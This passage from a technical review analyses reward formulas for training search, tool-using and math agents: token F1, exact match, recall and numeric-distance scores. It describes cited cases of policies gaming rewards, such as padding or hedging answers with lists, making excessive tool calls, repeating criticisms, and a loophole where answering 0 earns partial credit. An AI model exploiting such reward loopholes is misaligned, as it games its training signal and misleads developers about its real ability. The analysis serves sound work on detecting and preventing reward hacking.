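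The presence of a format term doesn't explain the differing results either. F1 did better in R1-Searcher, which deducted 2 points for a format error, but also in the 0.8B runs, which had no format term. Jayadas and colleagues make this point and leave open what triggers answer avoidance. Adding a format reward to exact match has mixed effects. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), it lowered the average score of a GRPO-trained Search-R1 agent from 39.6% to 37.6% with one model and raised it from 44.9% to 45.6% with another.

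The choice of algorithm fits the pattern better. Plain F1 did worse than exact match only under PPO with a single rollout per question. It did better under Reinforce++, GRPO and the GRPO variant used for MultiSearch, all of which have no critic and sample at least five rollouts per question. Part of the reason may be that partial credit helps GRPO learn from empty groups, which are less of a problem for PPO because it has a critic. That would explain a smaller advantage for F1 under PPO, but not its collapse. Xu and colleagues argue that a critic has trouble learning from sparse exact-match rewards, which would, if anything, favour F1 under PPO.

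The difficulty of the training questions fits the results about as well as the choice of algorithm does. F1's lead was largest in R1-Searcher, where 55% of the training questions had taken a similar model more than 20 attempts to answer. F1 led by 3.3 points on MuSiQue, where the untrained 0.8B model rarely matched a reference answer. On the easier mixture of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, F1 led by 1.3 points in one study and trailed by 0.9 and 3.1 in the other. The argument about empty groups predicts this order, but the studies with hard questions also did not use PPO, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

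Group size is linked to both. Exact match might have done better in the 0.8B runs with larger groups, but it still did badly in R1-Searcher, which used 16 rollouts. This suggests that group size isn't the full explanation, though the evidence is a single run with a strange failure on one dataset.

The most informative experiment would train agents on exact match and on F1, each with and without the 0.1 penalty for a missing answer, under both PPO and GRPO. If the penalty closes the gap between the rewards under both algorithms, the gap came from agents failing to give an answer. If F1 keeps its lead under GRPO even when every agent answers, partial credit has some other benefit. Running the GRPO half on an easy and a hard set of questions, with groups of 5 and 64, would show whether that benefit comes from empty groups.

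Each version would need about ten seeds. Across the three seeds that Jayadas and colleagues ran, the gaps have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a smaller experiment could easily miss a real 3-point difference. A full run of their 0.8B model cost $120 to $140 in rented computing, so testing the four rewards under GRPO on one dataset, with groups of five, would cost roughly $5,000. The experimenters should use a separate set of questions to choose checkpoints, and record how often agents answer, how accurate those answers are and in how many groups all attempts earn the same reward.

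Another test takes less compute because it needs no new training. Whenever an existing agent runs out of turns or tokens, the experimenter could ask it for an answer based on what it has found so far, and score that answer. If the agents trained on exact match then scored as well as those trained on F1, they had been finding the information and only failing to report it.

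## How listing several answers raises an F1 score

Under token F1, an agent that can't decide between several answers can list them all instead of picking one or not answering. If one is right, recall is perfect and only precision drops, so the list still earns part of the reward.

### When a second candidate pays

Suppose a question has one reference answer, and the agent has found several candidates that all have $m$ words and share none. If it lists $k$ of them and one is right, the answer has $km$ words, $m$ of which are in the reference, so

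$$F_1=\frac{2m}{km+m}=\frac{2}{k+1}$$

A right answer given alone scores 1. In a list of two it scores 0.67, and in a list of three 0.50. If the listed candidates have a total probability $S$ of including the right one, the expected score is $2S/(k+1)$. Adding another candidate with probability $p$ raises the expected score if

$$\frac{2(S+p)}{k+2}>\frac{2S}{k+1},\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{S}{k+1}$$

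With one candidate on the list, $S$ is that candidate's probability, so adding a second raises the expected score when it is more than half as probable as the first. In general, the threshold is half the expected score of the list so far. An agent that expects to score 0.20 gains by adding any candidate with a probability above 10%, so the incentive to list is strongest on the questions the agent knows least about. An agent that considers candidates from most to least probable can stop at the first one that fails the test, because all later ones fail too.

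The earlier question was about the birthplace of Britney Spears, who was born in McComb, Mississippi, and grew up in Kentwood, Louisiana. Suppose an agent gives McComb a probability of 50%, Kentwood 35%, and Orlando, Florida, 15%. In a second case, an agent knows only that a book came out in the 1930s and considers all ten years equally likely. The table lists the expected scores for both cases.

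| Answer | EM | Cover exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McComb | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| McComb and Kentwood | 0 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| All three places | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One year | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two years | 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| All ten years | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Exact match gives any list of several answers a score of 0, so the best choice is always the single most likely answer. Cover exact match does not penalise extra candidates, so the best choice is to list them all. Under token F1, the best choice is to list two of the three places and all ten of the years. When $n$ candidates are equally likely, a list of $k$ of them has an expected F1 of $2k/(n(k+1))$, which rises with each added candidate, so the best list includes all $n$.

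However, listing several answers always gives less than double the score the agent would expect from its best single answer. If $p_1$ is the probability of the most likely candidate, then $S$ is at most $kp_1$, so the expected score is at most $2k/(k+1)$ times $p_1$, which is less than $2p_1$.

A small change in wording can remove the gain. Writing "or" between McComb and Kentwood adds a fifth word to the answer, which lowers the expected score from 0.57 to 0.49, just below the score for McComb alone. The agent also has less reason to list both answers when they share words. On the Prussian question, "Frederick William I II of Prussia" scores 0.91 whichever king is right, but naming only the wrong king still scores 0.80. If the agent is choosing between these two kings, combining them raises the expected score only when the less likely one has a probability above 45%, compared with 33% for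 two candidates that share no words.

In GRPO, a list's advantage depends on how well the other rollouts do. Suppose the reference is McComb and, of five rollouts, two answer McComb, two answer Kentwood and one lists both. The list gets an advantage of +0.29. If the other four had all answered McComb, its advantage would have been −2.0. Training therefore encourages lists on questions the policy often gets wrong and discourages them on questions it usually gets right.

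### Rewards that make extra answers free

The clearest cases of this behaviour come from rewards with no precision term, but *ZeroSearch* seems to attribute it to exact match. The paper trains search agents with a second language model in place of a real search engine. In preliminary runs with a reward it describes as exact match, the policy often wrote excessively long answers to improve its chance of including the right one. *ZeroSearch* therefore switched to token F1.

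Strict exact match can't have rewarded those answers, because any extra word left after normalisation brings the score to 0. *ZeroSearch* uses this strict definition to test finished agents, but its preliminary reward was probably cover exact match. This is an inference from the agent's behaviour, since the paper doesn't specify the variant, but an agent that Song and colleagues trained on cover exact match also padded its answers. The result is therefore better evidence for preferring token F1 over cover exact match than over strict exact match.

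The closest documented case of listing in question answering involves token recall without precision. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, trained search agents to fill in missing parts of Wikipedia paragraphs and to answer questions. When the reward for the answer was token recall, the policy padded its answers with irrelevant text. They then subtracted a penalty for length. With $a$ words in the answer, $r$ in the reference and a recall of $R$, the score was

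$$R-0.2\,\min\left(\max\left(\log_2\frac{a}{8r},\,0\right),\,4\right)$$

The policy still gamed this reward by listing possible answers. The penalty starts only when the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference, so an agent can list eight candidates, each as long as the reference, without penalty. In the example with ten possible years, listing all ten would score 0.94, compared with an expected 0.10 for one guess. The penalty is also capped at 0.8, so even a very long list scores 0.2 if it includes the right answer. Wu and colleagues got much better results when a model with 72 billion parameters judged each answer right or wrong.

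Models have gamed recall in the same way when writing criticisms. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained a model to criticise two responses and then choose the better one. Part of the reward depended on how well its criticisms matched a human's. When the reward used recall to measure this match, the model learned to write too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse while its training reward rose.

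Wang and colleagues adopted F1 instead, and gave the full bonus whenever F1 was above 0.5 and the model had also chosen the right response. This threshold lets the model add some padding without losing any of the bonus. If the human made one point and the model makes two, one of which matches, F1 is 0.67, and the model gets the whole bonus if it chose the right response. In long training runs that used F1 and a learned estimate of the match, the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Repetition could raise the reward by increasing precision if the scorer counted each copy as another match. Wang and colleagues then told the scorer to check for repeated arguments first.

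### A precision term in chemistry tool use

The most direct test of a precision term comes from agents that call tools instead of writing short answers. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions by calling programs that look up compounds and calculate their properties. Each question has a reference chain of two to six calls, 3.15 on average. One reward was the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments. Another was the F1 of the agent's calls, which also penalizes unnecessary ones.

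| | Recall reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per question | 18.33 | 3.06 |
| Precision in choosing tools | 19.7% | 94.3% |
| Recall in choosing tools | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Calls that repeated a tool | 49.6% | 1.1% |
| Attempts that ran out of calls without an answer | 97.0% | 0.0% |

The agent trained on recall found nearly all the right tools by calling almost every tool, but it hardly ever reached an answer. Two other rewards with a precision term also kept the number of calls within 0.1 of the reference average. Dariani and colleagues ran these comparisons without first showing the model worked examples. Such examples might have hidden the problem by helping the model use tools better from the start.

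The precision term worked this well partly because the agent could learn which calls a question needed. The half-the-score rule also applies when a reference has several items. If an agent makes $k$ calls and expects $h$ of them to match a reference chain of $r$ calls, its expected F1 is $2h/(k+r)$, and one more call raises that score if its chance of matching exceeds half of it, $h/(k+r)$. The trained agent reached 92% F1 for choosing tools, so an extra call would need more than about a 46% chance of matching to raise its score. A search agent that expects to score 0.20 on a hard question can raise its score by adding an answer with just over a 10% chance of matching, so it has much more reason to hedge under the same precision term.

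### Questions with several right answers

A list of several answers is sometimes correct. One question in MuSiQue asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, has recorded for labels owned by Warner Music Group and by Sony Music Entertainment, but the dataset lists only Warner as the correct answer. An agent that names only Sony gets 0 on exact match, and so does an agent that gives the fuller answer by naming both.

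Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A2Search*, looked for such questions automatically. They ran five existing search agents 16 times each on 49,938 training questions and removed the answers that meant the same as the reference. If an agent never found the reference for a question, they dropped all its answers to that question, assuming it couldn't solve it. Four language models then checked whether the search results supported each remaining answer, and the researchers kept the answers that at least three models accepted. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of 100 of these answers. Finally, one of the four models merged different wordings of the same answer.

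The procedure found alternative answers for 27.6% of the questions in MuSiQue, 19.3% in Natural Questions and 7.2% in 2WikiMultiHopQA. When only one reference answer is stored, training penalises a policy for giving these alternatives, even when the policy's search results support them.

Zhang and colleagues then trained agents with GRPO on the expanded references. Their reward uses answer-level F1, with exact match deciding whether each answer is a hit:

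$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{format invalid}\\ 0.1 & \text{format valid, no hits}\\ 1-\alpha\,(1-F_1) & \text{format valid, at least one hit}\end{cases}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the cost of an imperfect list. On a question with one reference, a list of $k$ answers that includes it has an F1 of $2/(k+1)$. Let the two likeliest answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Listing both beats giving the first alone if

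$$(p_1+p_2)\left(0.9-\frac{\alpha}{3}\right)>0.9\,p_1,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad \frac{p_2}{p_1}>\frac{\alpha}{2.7-\alpha}$$

The 0.9 is the difference between the reward for a perfect answer, 1, and the reward for a wrong one, 0.1. The same method gives the threshold for adding a third answer, which is $\alpha/(5.4-3\alpha)$ times the combined probability of the first two.

| $\alpha$ | Second answer pays above | Third answer pays above | Reward for ten answers, one right | Answers given in training |
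|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% of the first's probability | 4% of the first two's total | 0.84 | many, rising quickly |
| 0.4 | 17% | 10% | 0.67 | a moderate number |
| 0.8 | 42% | 27% | 0.35 | nearly one |

The last column gives the results of training a 7-billion-parameter agent at each setting, and their order agrees with the thresholds. At $\alpha=0.2$, an agent loses so little by adding answers that it should list almost anything plausible. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.4 as a compromise.

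A low $\alpha$ encourages hedging between rival answers, but it doesn't make an agent more likely to report real alternatives. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1 to its first answer being a reference and probability $q$ to a second answer being another. F1 is 2/3 if the agent omits a valid second answer or adds an invalid one. Either mistake lowers the reward by $\alpha/3$, so adding the second answer raises the expected reward when $q$ is above one half, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

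The trained agents did better than agents trained on the same questions with only the original references. On four datasets of multi-step questions, their average answer-level F1 was 48.4% against 44.4% at 7 billion parameters, and 43.1% against 35.8% at 3 billion. Most of this lead could come from hedging, because answers were scored against the single references supplied with the datasets, and listing several answers can raise the expected score even when only one is valid. AmbigQA is a better test because people wrote its alternative answers, an average of 2.1 per question. The larger agent scored 48.1% on it, against 44.6% for the version trained on single references.

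Zhang and colleagues considered a different possibility, that the agent might have gained by listing several wordings of one answer. Their training reward counts such wordings as one hit, so extra wordings lower precision. They also repeated the tests with an LLM judge, and the larger agent still led on the multi-step questions, 62.7% to 57.5%. This makes rewording an unlikely explanation, but a judge that accepts the right answer within a list doesn't rule out hedging between different answers.

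Their own counts suggest that the agent hedged. They searched the test sets for questions with valid alternative answers, and the agent gave several answers to far more questions than they found.

| Dataset | Questions with valid alternatives found | Questions given more than one answer |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 19.7% | 47.1% |
| HotpotQA | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 8.6% | 21.2% |

The first column is a coarse estimate and probably misses some alternatives, since it can include only answers that the older agents found. But it would have to miss more than half of the alternatives for all the lists to be justified. The agent also gave more than three answers to 6.9% of the MuSiQue questions, and the overall average of 2.26 answers implies that these lists had about 11 answers each. A list of 11 with one right answer still scores 0.67 at $\alpha=0.4$.

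### Whether plain token F1 has produced lists

No published training run appears to show plain token F1 leading an agent to list rival answers. Researchers have instead documented agents that stop answering under this reward. Song and colleagues found longer responses with token F1 than with exact match, but a response includes the reasoning as well as the answer. Their F1-trained agent also scored far higher on exact match than the agent trained on exact match, which would be hard to do by listing answers, since such lists score 0 on exact match.

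The test results of Jayadas and colleagues put an upper limit on how common lists containing the reference answer were in their runs. Cover exact match counts such a list as right and exact match counts it as wrong, so the share of answers that were such lists can be no larger than the gap between the two scores.

| Run trained on plain token F1 | Cover exact match | Exact match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
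| Seed 42 | 39.4% | 31.3% | 8.1 points |
| Seed 43 | 35.5% | 29.1% | 6.4 points |
| Seed 44 | 39.7% | 35.2% | 4.5 points |

Lists containing the right answer therefore made up at most 6.3% of answers on average, and the true figure is probably much lower, because full sentences and harmless extra words also widen the gap. In the runs with a 0.1 floor, the gap was 4.6 to 5.6 points. This check can't detect lists in which every answer was wrong. A developer could run it throughout training with almost no extra work, and read a sample of answers if the gap started to grow.

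The run with $\alpha=0.8$ in *A2Search* is indirect evidence that plain token F1 may not lead an agent to list several answers. In that run, adding a second answer raised the expected reward if its probability was more than 42% of the first one's, a slightly lower threshold than the 50% under plain token F1. The agent still ended up giving nearly one answer per question, even though its prompt allowed several and some training questions rewarded them. An agent trained on plain F1 and prompted for one answer would have less incentive to list more.

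Several things could explain why agents don't respond to the incentive to list several answers. Training can reinforce only what the policy samples, and an agent whose prompt shows a single short answer may almost never try a list. The template in *ZeroSearch*, for instance, gives "Beijing" as its example of a final answer. The gain is also modest. In the McComb example it is 0.07, and it disappears if the agent writes "or". Finally, a policy can give different answers in different rollouts without being uncertain within any of them. If one rollout finds a page about McComb and another finds a page about Kentwood, each may end with a confident answer and no second candidate to list. Stronger agents that keep track of several possibilities might list them.

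### Making lists less profitable

One remedy is to give precision more weight. In the weighted F-score that WebLeaper uses, where $\omega$ below 1 favours precision, a list of $k$ candidates that includes the right one scores $(1+\omega^2)/(k+\omega^2)$. Another candidate then pays if

$$p>\frac{S}{k+\omega^2}$$

| Reward | Second candidate pays if its probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| Cover exact match or token recall | 0 |
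| F-score with $\omega=2$ | 20% of the first's |
| Token F1 ($\omega=1$) | 50% of the first's |
| F-score with $\omega=0.5$ | 80% of the first's |
| Precision alone | never |
| Exact match | never |

With precision alone, a list's expected score is the average probability that its candidates are correct, which can't be higher than the probability for the most likely candidate.

Experiments on longer answers support adding precision to the reward. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and scientific questions, where the usual reward is a form of recall, the share of a rubric's points that a response covers. Training on that reward produced long responses with unnecessary and false statements. They then split each response into units of about a sentence and had a language model decide whether each unit was both necessary and correct. The share of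 units that passed gave a precision score, which they combined with coverage in an F-score. Responses became 2.6 times shorter with similar coverage. In one medical test, a judge preferred them to the untrained model's responses 68.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the model trained on coverage alone.

In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) compared several weightings for a customer-support agent. Coverage was the share of a human operator's verified claims that the agent's reply included, and precision was the share of the agent's claims that its own search results supported. The judge flagged replies that made unsupported claims, distorted evidence or broke response rules.

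| Reward | Replies flagged | Responses that met the customer's need |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage alone | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| F1 of precision and coverage | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| Precision alone | 24.8% | 61.8% |

Rewarding precision reduced the errors, but the agent also met fewer customers' needs. In later runs with extra terms in the reward, Stoianov and colleagues replaced F1 with $P(0.3+0.7C)$, where $P$ is precision and $C$ is coverage. The share of flagged replies fell from 17.2% to 12.3%, and the share of responses that met the customer's need rose slightly, from 59.1% to 60.5%. If a search agent's reward used this formula with precision measured against a single reference answer, a list of $k$ answers with one right would score $1/k$, the same as under precision alone, so listing would never help. Precision measured against search results, as in their system, wouldn't penalise a list whose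 rival answers all appeared in those results.

For short answers, extra weight on precision increases the reward for vagueness. When the reference is "16 March 1750", the answer "March 1750" scores 0.80 under token F1, 0.91 with $\omega=0.5$ and 1 under precision alone. The extra weight would remove an agent's reason to list several days, but it would also weaken its incentive to find the right one.

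Allowing only one answer avoids this problem if the program can enforce the limit. Splitting free text at commas doesn't work, because "McComb, Mississippi" is one answer. If the agent has to write each answer in a separate field, the program can count them, then score only the first or give 0 to any list. The agent could still put two places in one field, and token F1 would reward them. The limit would also prevent the agent from giving correct lists on the roughly one quarter of MuSiQue questions that have several valid answers, unless the prompt specified how many to give.

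Length limits are cruder because their effect depends on how long the candidates are. A limit of five words rules out a list of two full royal names but allows a list of five different years. The penalty in *MaskSearch* would work better if it started at the length of the reference instead of eight times that length. Even then, a list of two answers, one of them right, would score 0.80, more than the 0.67 it gets from token F1.

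A bonus for exact matches might work best with short answers. Suppose the reward is 2 for an exact match and the ordinary token F1 for anything else. Listing can never quite double the expected token F1, so the single likeliest candidate would always have a higher expected reward than a list, as long as the candidates have equal lengths and no words in common. The 2017 system *R³* used these two values, although its reader copied one span of text and so couldn't list rival answers. It also gave −1 to answers with no overlap. A search agent's reward should leave out this penalty, because a list is more likely to avoid it, which can make listing worthwhile again. In the example with ten possible years, a single guess would have an expected reward of −0.70 with the penalty and 0.20 without it, while the full list would earn 0.18 either way. As with *R³*, a right answer in other words would miss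 the bonus unless the dataset stored that wording too.

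## Numeric distance in mathematics and measurement

An agent that can give only one number can still hedge between several candidates by giving a number between them. Whether this raises its expected reward depends on how quickly the reward falls as the error grows, which varies widely among published formulas.

### Formulas for scoring a wrong number

The simplest formula gives full marks within a fixed tolerance and nothing outside it. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, trained a model on science and mathematics questions for Indian entrance exams. For a reference $y$, their scorer accepts a number $\hat y$ if

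$$|\hat y-y|\le\max\big(0.01\cdot\max(|\hat y|,|y|),\;0.01\big)$$

The tolerance is 1% for most numbers, so the rule accepts 420 when the reference is 417. For numbers below 1, the tolerance is a fixed 0.01. As written, the rule accepts 0 for any reference of 0.01 or less, including the charge of an electron in coulombs, about $1.6\times10^{-19}$.

*CrowdVLM-R1* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a far wider tolerance for counting objects in images, where any answer within 50% of the true count earns the full reward. If a photo shows 500 people, answers of 260 and 740 both earn it.

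Other formulas grade the answers inside the tolerance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, trained models to estimate values from charts that don't print them. With $d=|\hat y-y|/|y|$ for the relative error, their accuracy reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}\left(1-\dfrac{d}{0.02}\right)^2 & d<0.02\\[4pt] 0 & d\ge 0.02\end{cases}$$

With this formula, the reward falls steeply for small errors and levels off near the 2% limit, which is the opposite of how they describe it. An error of 0.5% reduces the reward by 44%, and an error of 1% reduces it by 75%. The curve they describe would be $1-(d/0.02)^2$, which reduces the reward by 6% and 25% for the same errors.

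A Gaussian curve flattens near its peak. *REC-RL* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2026) used $e^{-20d^2}$, cut off at an error of 50%, as a reward to train models to count the objects that fit a phrase such as "green pears on the table".

The last type of formula gives some credit at any distance. Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, use one for wrong answers to mathematics problems:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+|\hat y-y|/\max(|y|,1)}$$

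The denominator is at least 1, which avoids division by zero and keeps a small error from looking enormous when the reference value is near zero. The table applies four of these formulas to the earlier baseball question, whose reference answer is 519 at bats.

| Answer | Relative error | 1% tolerance | Chart formula | Gaussian | CADENCE's $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.2% | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
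| 514 | 1.0% | 1 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 3.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 42% | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

### The best guess under each formula

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the answer 10 and 0.3 each to 50 and 60. Under exact match, it should answer 10, the most probable value.

If the reward falls in proportion to the absolute error, the model should answer 50. Its expected error is then $0.4\times40+0.3\times10=19$, compared with 23 for an answer of 60 and 27 for an answer of 10. In general, the median minimises the expected absolute error. The mean minimises the expected squared error, so if the reward falls with the square of the error, the best answer is

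$$0.4\times10+0.3\times50+0.3\times60=37$$

The model is certain that 37 is wrong, yet no other answer has a higher expected reward.

| Reward | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 10 |
| 1% tolerance | 10 |
| Chart formula | 10 |
| CADENCE's $p$ | 10 |
| Absolute error | 50 |
| Squared error | 37 |
| Gaussian | about 54 |
| 50% tolerance | anything between 30 and 75 |

The shape of the curve near zero error explains most of these differences. The Gaussian is nearly flat there, so moving from 50 to 54 loses little reward if the reference is 50 and gains a lot if it is 60. The chart formula and CADENCE's $p$ are steepest at zero error and then flatten out. Between two candidate answers, the expected reward under such a curve is always highest at one of the two. The chart formula, which lacks the gentle slope near zero error that Zhang and colleagues describe, therefore discourages compromise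 answers.

CADENCE's formula also favours low guesses, because it divides the error by the reference. Guessing 10 when the answer is 50 gives an error of 80%, but guessing 50 when the answer is 10 gives an error of 400%. If both answers were equally likely, a guess of 10 would have an expected $p$ of 0.78 and a guess of 50 only 0.60.

When measurements disagree, a number between them can be a sensible estimate, such as 54 when two ways of counting a crowd give 50 and 60. But if two ways of solving an equation give 50 and 60, at least one method is wrong, and 54 is almost certainly wrong too.

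### Partial credit in CADENCE

Jha and Kumar trained a student model with 0.5 billion parameters to imitate a mathematics model three times its size. The student writes its own solutions, and training moves its choice of each token toward the teacher's. A separate reward scores the final answers. For each problem the student writes four solutions, and the reward for each is

$$r=\begin{cases}0.30+0.15\,C & \text{right}\\ 0.10\,p & \text{wrong, but a number}\\ 0 & \text{no readable number}\end{cases}$$

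where $C$ is the share of the four solutions that give the most common answer. A right answer earns at least 0.34, since $C$ can't be less than one quarter, and even the nearest miss earns less than a third of that.

In the first 100 training steps, about 49% of the solutions were right. About 12% of the wrong ones had a $p$ above 0.1, which raised the share with a meaningful reward to about 55%. (The paper's abstract gives the starting share as 38%, which doesn't match this measurement.) Jha and Kumar call the increase modest.

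The 12% share is also oddly small. Any number from 0 up to nearly ten times a positive reference has a $p$ above 0.1, so the other 88% of wrong solutions must have been wildly off or had no readable answer. The student could write only 192 tokens per solution, and many solutions may have reached that limit before giving an answer.

Removing the partial credit lowered the student's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 69.8% to 66.3%. Each figure is the average of five seeds, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 points, so the drop is probably not due to chance. It was the largest drop from removing any one of nine components. But the nine drops add up to 18.5 points, while the version without any of CADENCE's additions scored only 6.7 points below the full system. The components evidently depend on one another, so the 3.5-point drop can't be attributed to the partial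 reward alone.

The ablation also doesn't show that closeness matters, because removing the term removes every reward for producing a readable number. An older experiment suggests that rewarding readable numbers could matter more than rewarding closeness. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the same small reward to every wrong answer that was a number, however far off.

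| Reward for any wrong number | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.6% |
| 0.1 | 45.9% |
| 0.2 | 50.5% |
| 0.3 | 45.4% |

At its best setting, this flat reward gained 5.9 points without measuring distance. The settings on either side gained only about a point each, so part of the 5.9 may be luck. The two systems also differ in model, algorithm and training method, so the sizes of their gains are hard to compare. Running CADENCE with a flat 0.05 for every readable wrong answer would show directly whether its formula adds anything.

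### Answering 0 to every question

CADENCE's formula has an obvious loophole. If the reference is 1 or more in size, an answer of 0 is off by exactly the reference, so

$$p=\frac{1}{1+|y|/|y|}=\frac12$$

For a smaller reference, $p$ is even higher. A student that answered 0 to every question would therefore earn at least half of the partial credit. Answering 1 would do slightly better when the references are positive whole numbers, as they usually are in grade-school problems. With a reference of 10, answering 1 gives a $p$ of 0.53.

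The weighting makes this a bad strategy overall. Half of 0.10 is 0.05, whereas the untrained student, which solves 48.7% of GSM8K problems, would average at least 0.16 from its right answers alone.

However, the weighting isn't enough on problems the student can rarely solve. If 88% of wrong solutions had a $p$ of 0.1 or less, the average reward for a wrong solution was at most 0.021, less than half the reward for answering 0. If the student's wrong attempts at a problem are typical and it solves that problem less than about 7% of the time, answering 0 would earn more reward on average than trying to solve it.

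The training data doesn't close the loophole either, since an answer of 0 still earns exactly half of the partial credit when the reference is an ordinary whole number. But the student is unlikely to develop the habit of answering 0, because the teacher would rarely follow a worked solution with an unrelated 0, and training moves the student toward the teacher's choices. The run is also short, with 400 steps of four problems each and 6,400 solutions in all, so the student has few chances to discover the trick.

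The final score of 69.8% shows that the student doesn't answer 0 to every problem, but it could still answer 0 to some of the problems it gets wrong. Jha and Kumar don't report how often the student repeats the same wrong answer. A developer could check by counting the most common wrong answers before and after training. If a wrong answer is rewarded on many questions, the student can learn to give it more and more often.

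The loophole would be more dangerous under GRPO. CADENCE multiplies its updates by the raw reward, so a reward of 0.05 has a small effect. If one answer in a group were 0 and the other three were unreadable, GRPO would reinforce the 0 as strongly as it would a lone right answer. It does the same with chance overlaps under token F1.

A simple fix is to replace $p$ with $\max(0,\,2p-1)$. An answer of 0 then scores 0 when the reference is 1 or more, while an answer 10% off still scores 0.82. This reduces the incentive to give a constant answer but doesn't remove it, because a constant such as 10 would still get credit whenever the reference is close to it.

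### Errors with a natural scale

When the answer is a measurement, the task often indicates how large an error must be to matter. In *Reasoning Over Space* (2026), a model predicts the next place a person will visit. The distance part of its reward gives full credit within about 100 metres and none beyond 3 kilometres, which suits a choice between places in one city. In *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (2026), a model guesses where in the world someone took a photo. Its reward keeps falling out to 20,000 kilometres, roughly the greatest distance between two points on Earth.

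The scale can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues write that they chose their 2% limit after a study in which people's estimates consistently fell within that margin. Yet people scored 78.6% on their benchmark, which uses the same limit, so about a fifth of human answers missed it. Relative error also suits charts poorly, because the precision of a reading depends on the axis. On an axis from 0 to 100, misreading a bar by one unit is an error of 1.1% if the bar is at 90 and 10% if it is at 10. Dividing the error by the length of the axis would give 1% in both cases.

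Distance also means little unless the model has identified the right quantity. In *World2VLM* (2026), a model works out how a camera moved between two views, including the type, direction and size of the motion. The reward gives credit for the number only if the type and direction are right. Otherwise, an answer of 30 degrees to the left would get full numeric credit when the camera had turned 30 degrees to the right.

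Exact matching causes a different problem when the answers are measurements. Dariani and colleagues, who trained the chemistry agent described earlier, also tried a reward that checked whether the final answer repeated verbatim every value returned by the reference tool calls. Of the numeric values, 57% matched exactly and 92% were within 1%. If a question had three such values and each matched independently, all three would match 19% of the time under the exact rule and 78% of the time with a 1% tolerance. Dariani and colleagues concluded that the check added noise, and the reward version that included it was the least stable. They did not train with a tolerance, so it is unknown whether one would have fixed the instability.

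A tolerance would be wrong for some of the same agent's numbers. In one of its rollouts, the first tool returns 612298, a compound's identifier in a public database, and the second returns the compound's molecular weight, 217.06. An answer of 217 for the weight is fine for most purposes, but a 1% tolerance on the identifier would accept more than 12,000 other numbers, none of which refers to that compound.

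Most mathematics answers are more like the identifier. If there are 417 ways to seat some guests, then 420 is wrong, and a wrong method may give a closer answer than a sound method with a small slip. A tolerance makes sense for rounding, as when an exam question asks for a decimal, but it should be no wider than the rounding requires. A wider tolerance lowered the final accuracy in Egashira and colleagues' experiments on decimal sums. Verma recommends graded rewards in general, suggesting F1 for sets of answers and overlap for image regions, but for mathematics recommends credit for the solution process instead of numeric closeness.

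### Graded and binary rewards compared

The largest reported benefit of graded rewards is in counting. Wang and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 3,803 images of crowded scenes, including sheep, pedestrians and cars. One version of the reward used the 50% tolerance described earlier. The other gave a reward of $1.5-d$ to answers within the same tolerance and zero to the rest. The table shows the average error, in objects, on new images of the same kinds.

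| True count | 3B, tolerance | 3B, graded | 7B, tolerance | 7B, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 21–50 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 7.0 |
| Over 50 | 67.8 | 52.5 | 83.0 | 50.8 |

When the average also included a set of manatee images that the models had not trained on, the graded reward reduced the error from 32.4 to 25.2 for the smaller model and from 38.8 to 24.1 for the larger one. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct counts gave errors of 29.9 and 27.5, so reinforcement learning beat it only with the graded reward.

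However, the binary reward in this comparison was very lenient. Once all of a model's guesses for an image are within 50%, they get the same reward and the image produces no update. This fits the training curves, where the binary reward hardly rose in the second half of training while the graded one kept climbing. A 5% tolerance would also have given many of those guesses different rewards, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would have worked.

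The exact shape of the curve seems to matter less. Liu and colleagues compared their Gaussian with the linear $1.5-d$ reward on a 3-billion-parameter model. The average error was 5.68 on the validation images and 5.62 on the test images with the Gaussian, and 5.65 and 5.86 with the linear reward. Accuracy was nearly the same even though, at an error of 25%, the Gaussian gives 29% of its maximum reward and the linear formula gives 83%. Asking the model for a range as well, and rewarding ranges that were narrow and contained the true count, reduced both errors to 5.48.

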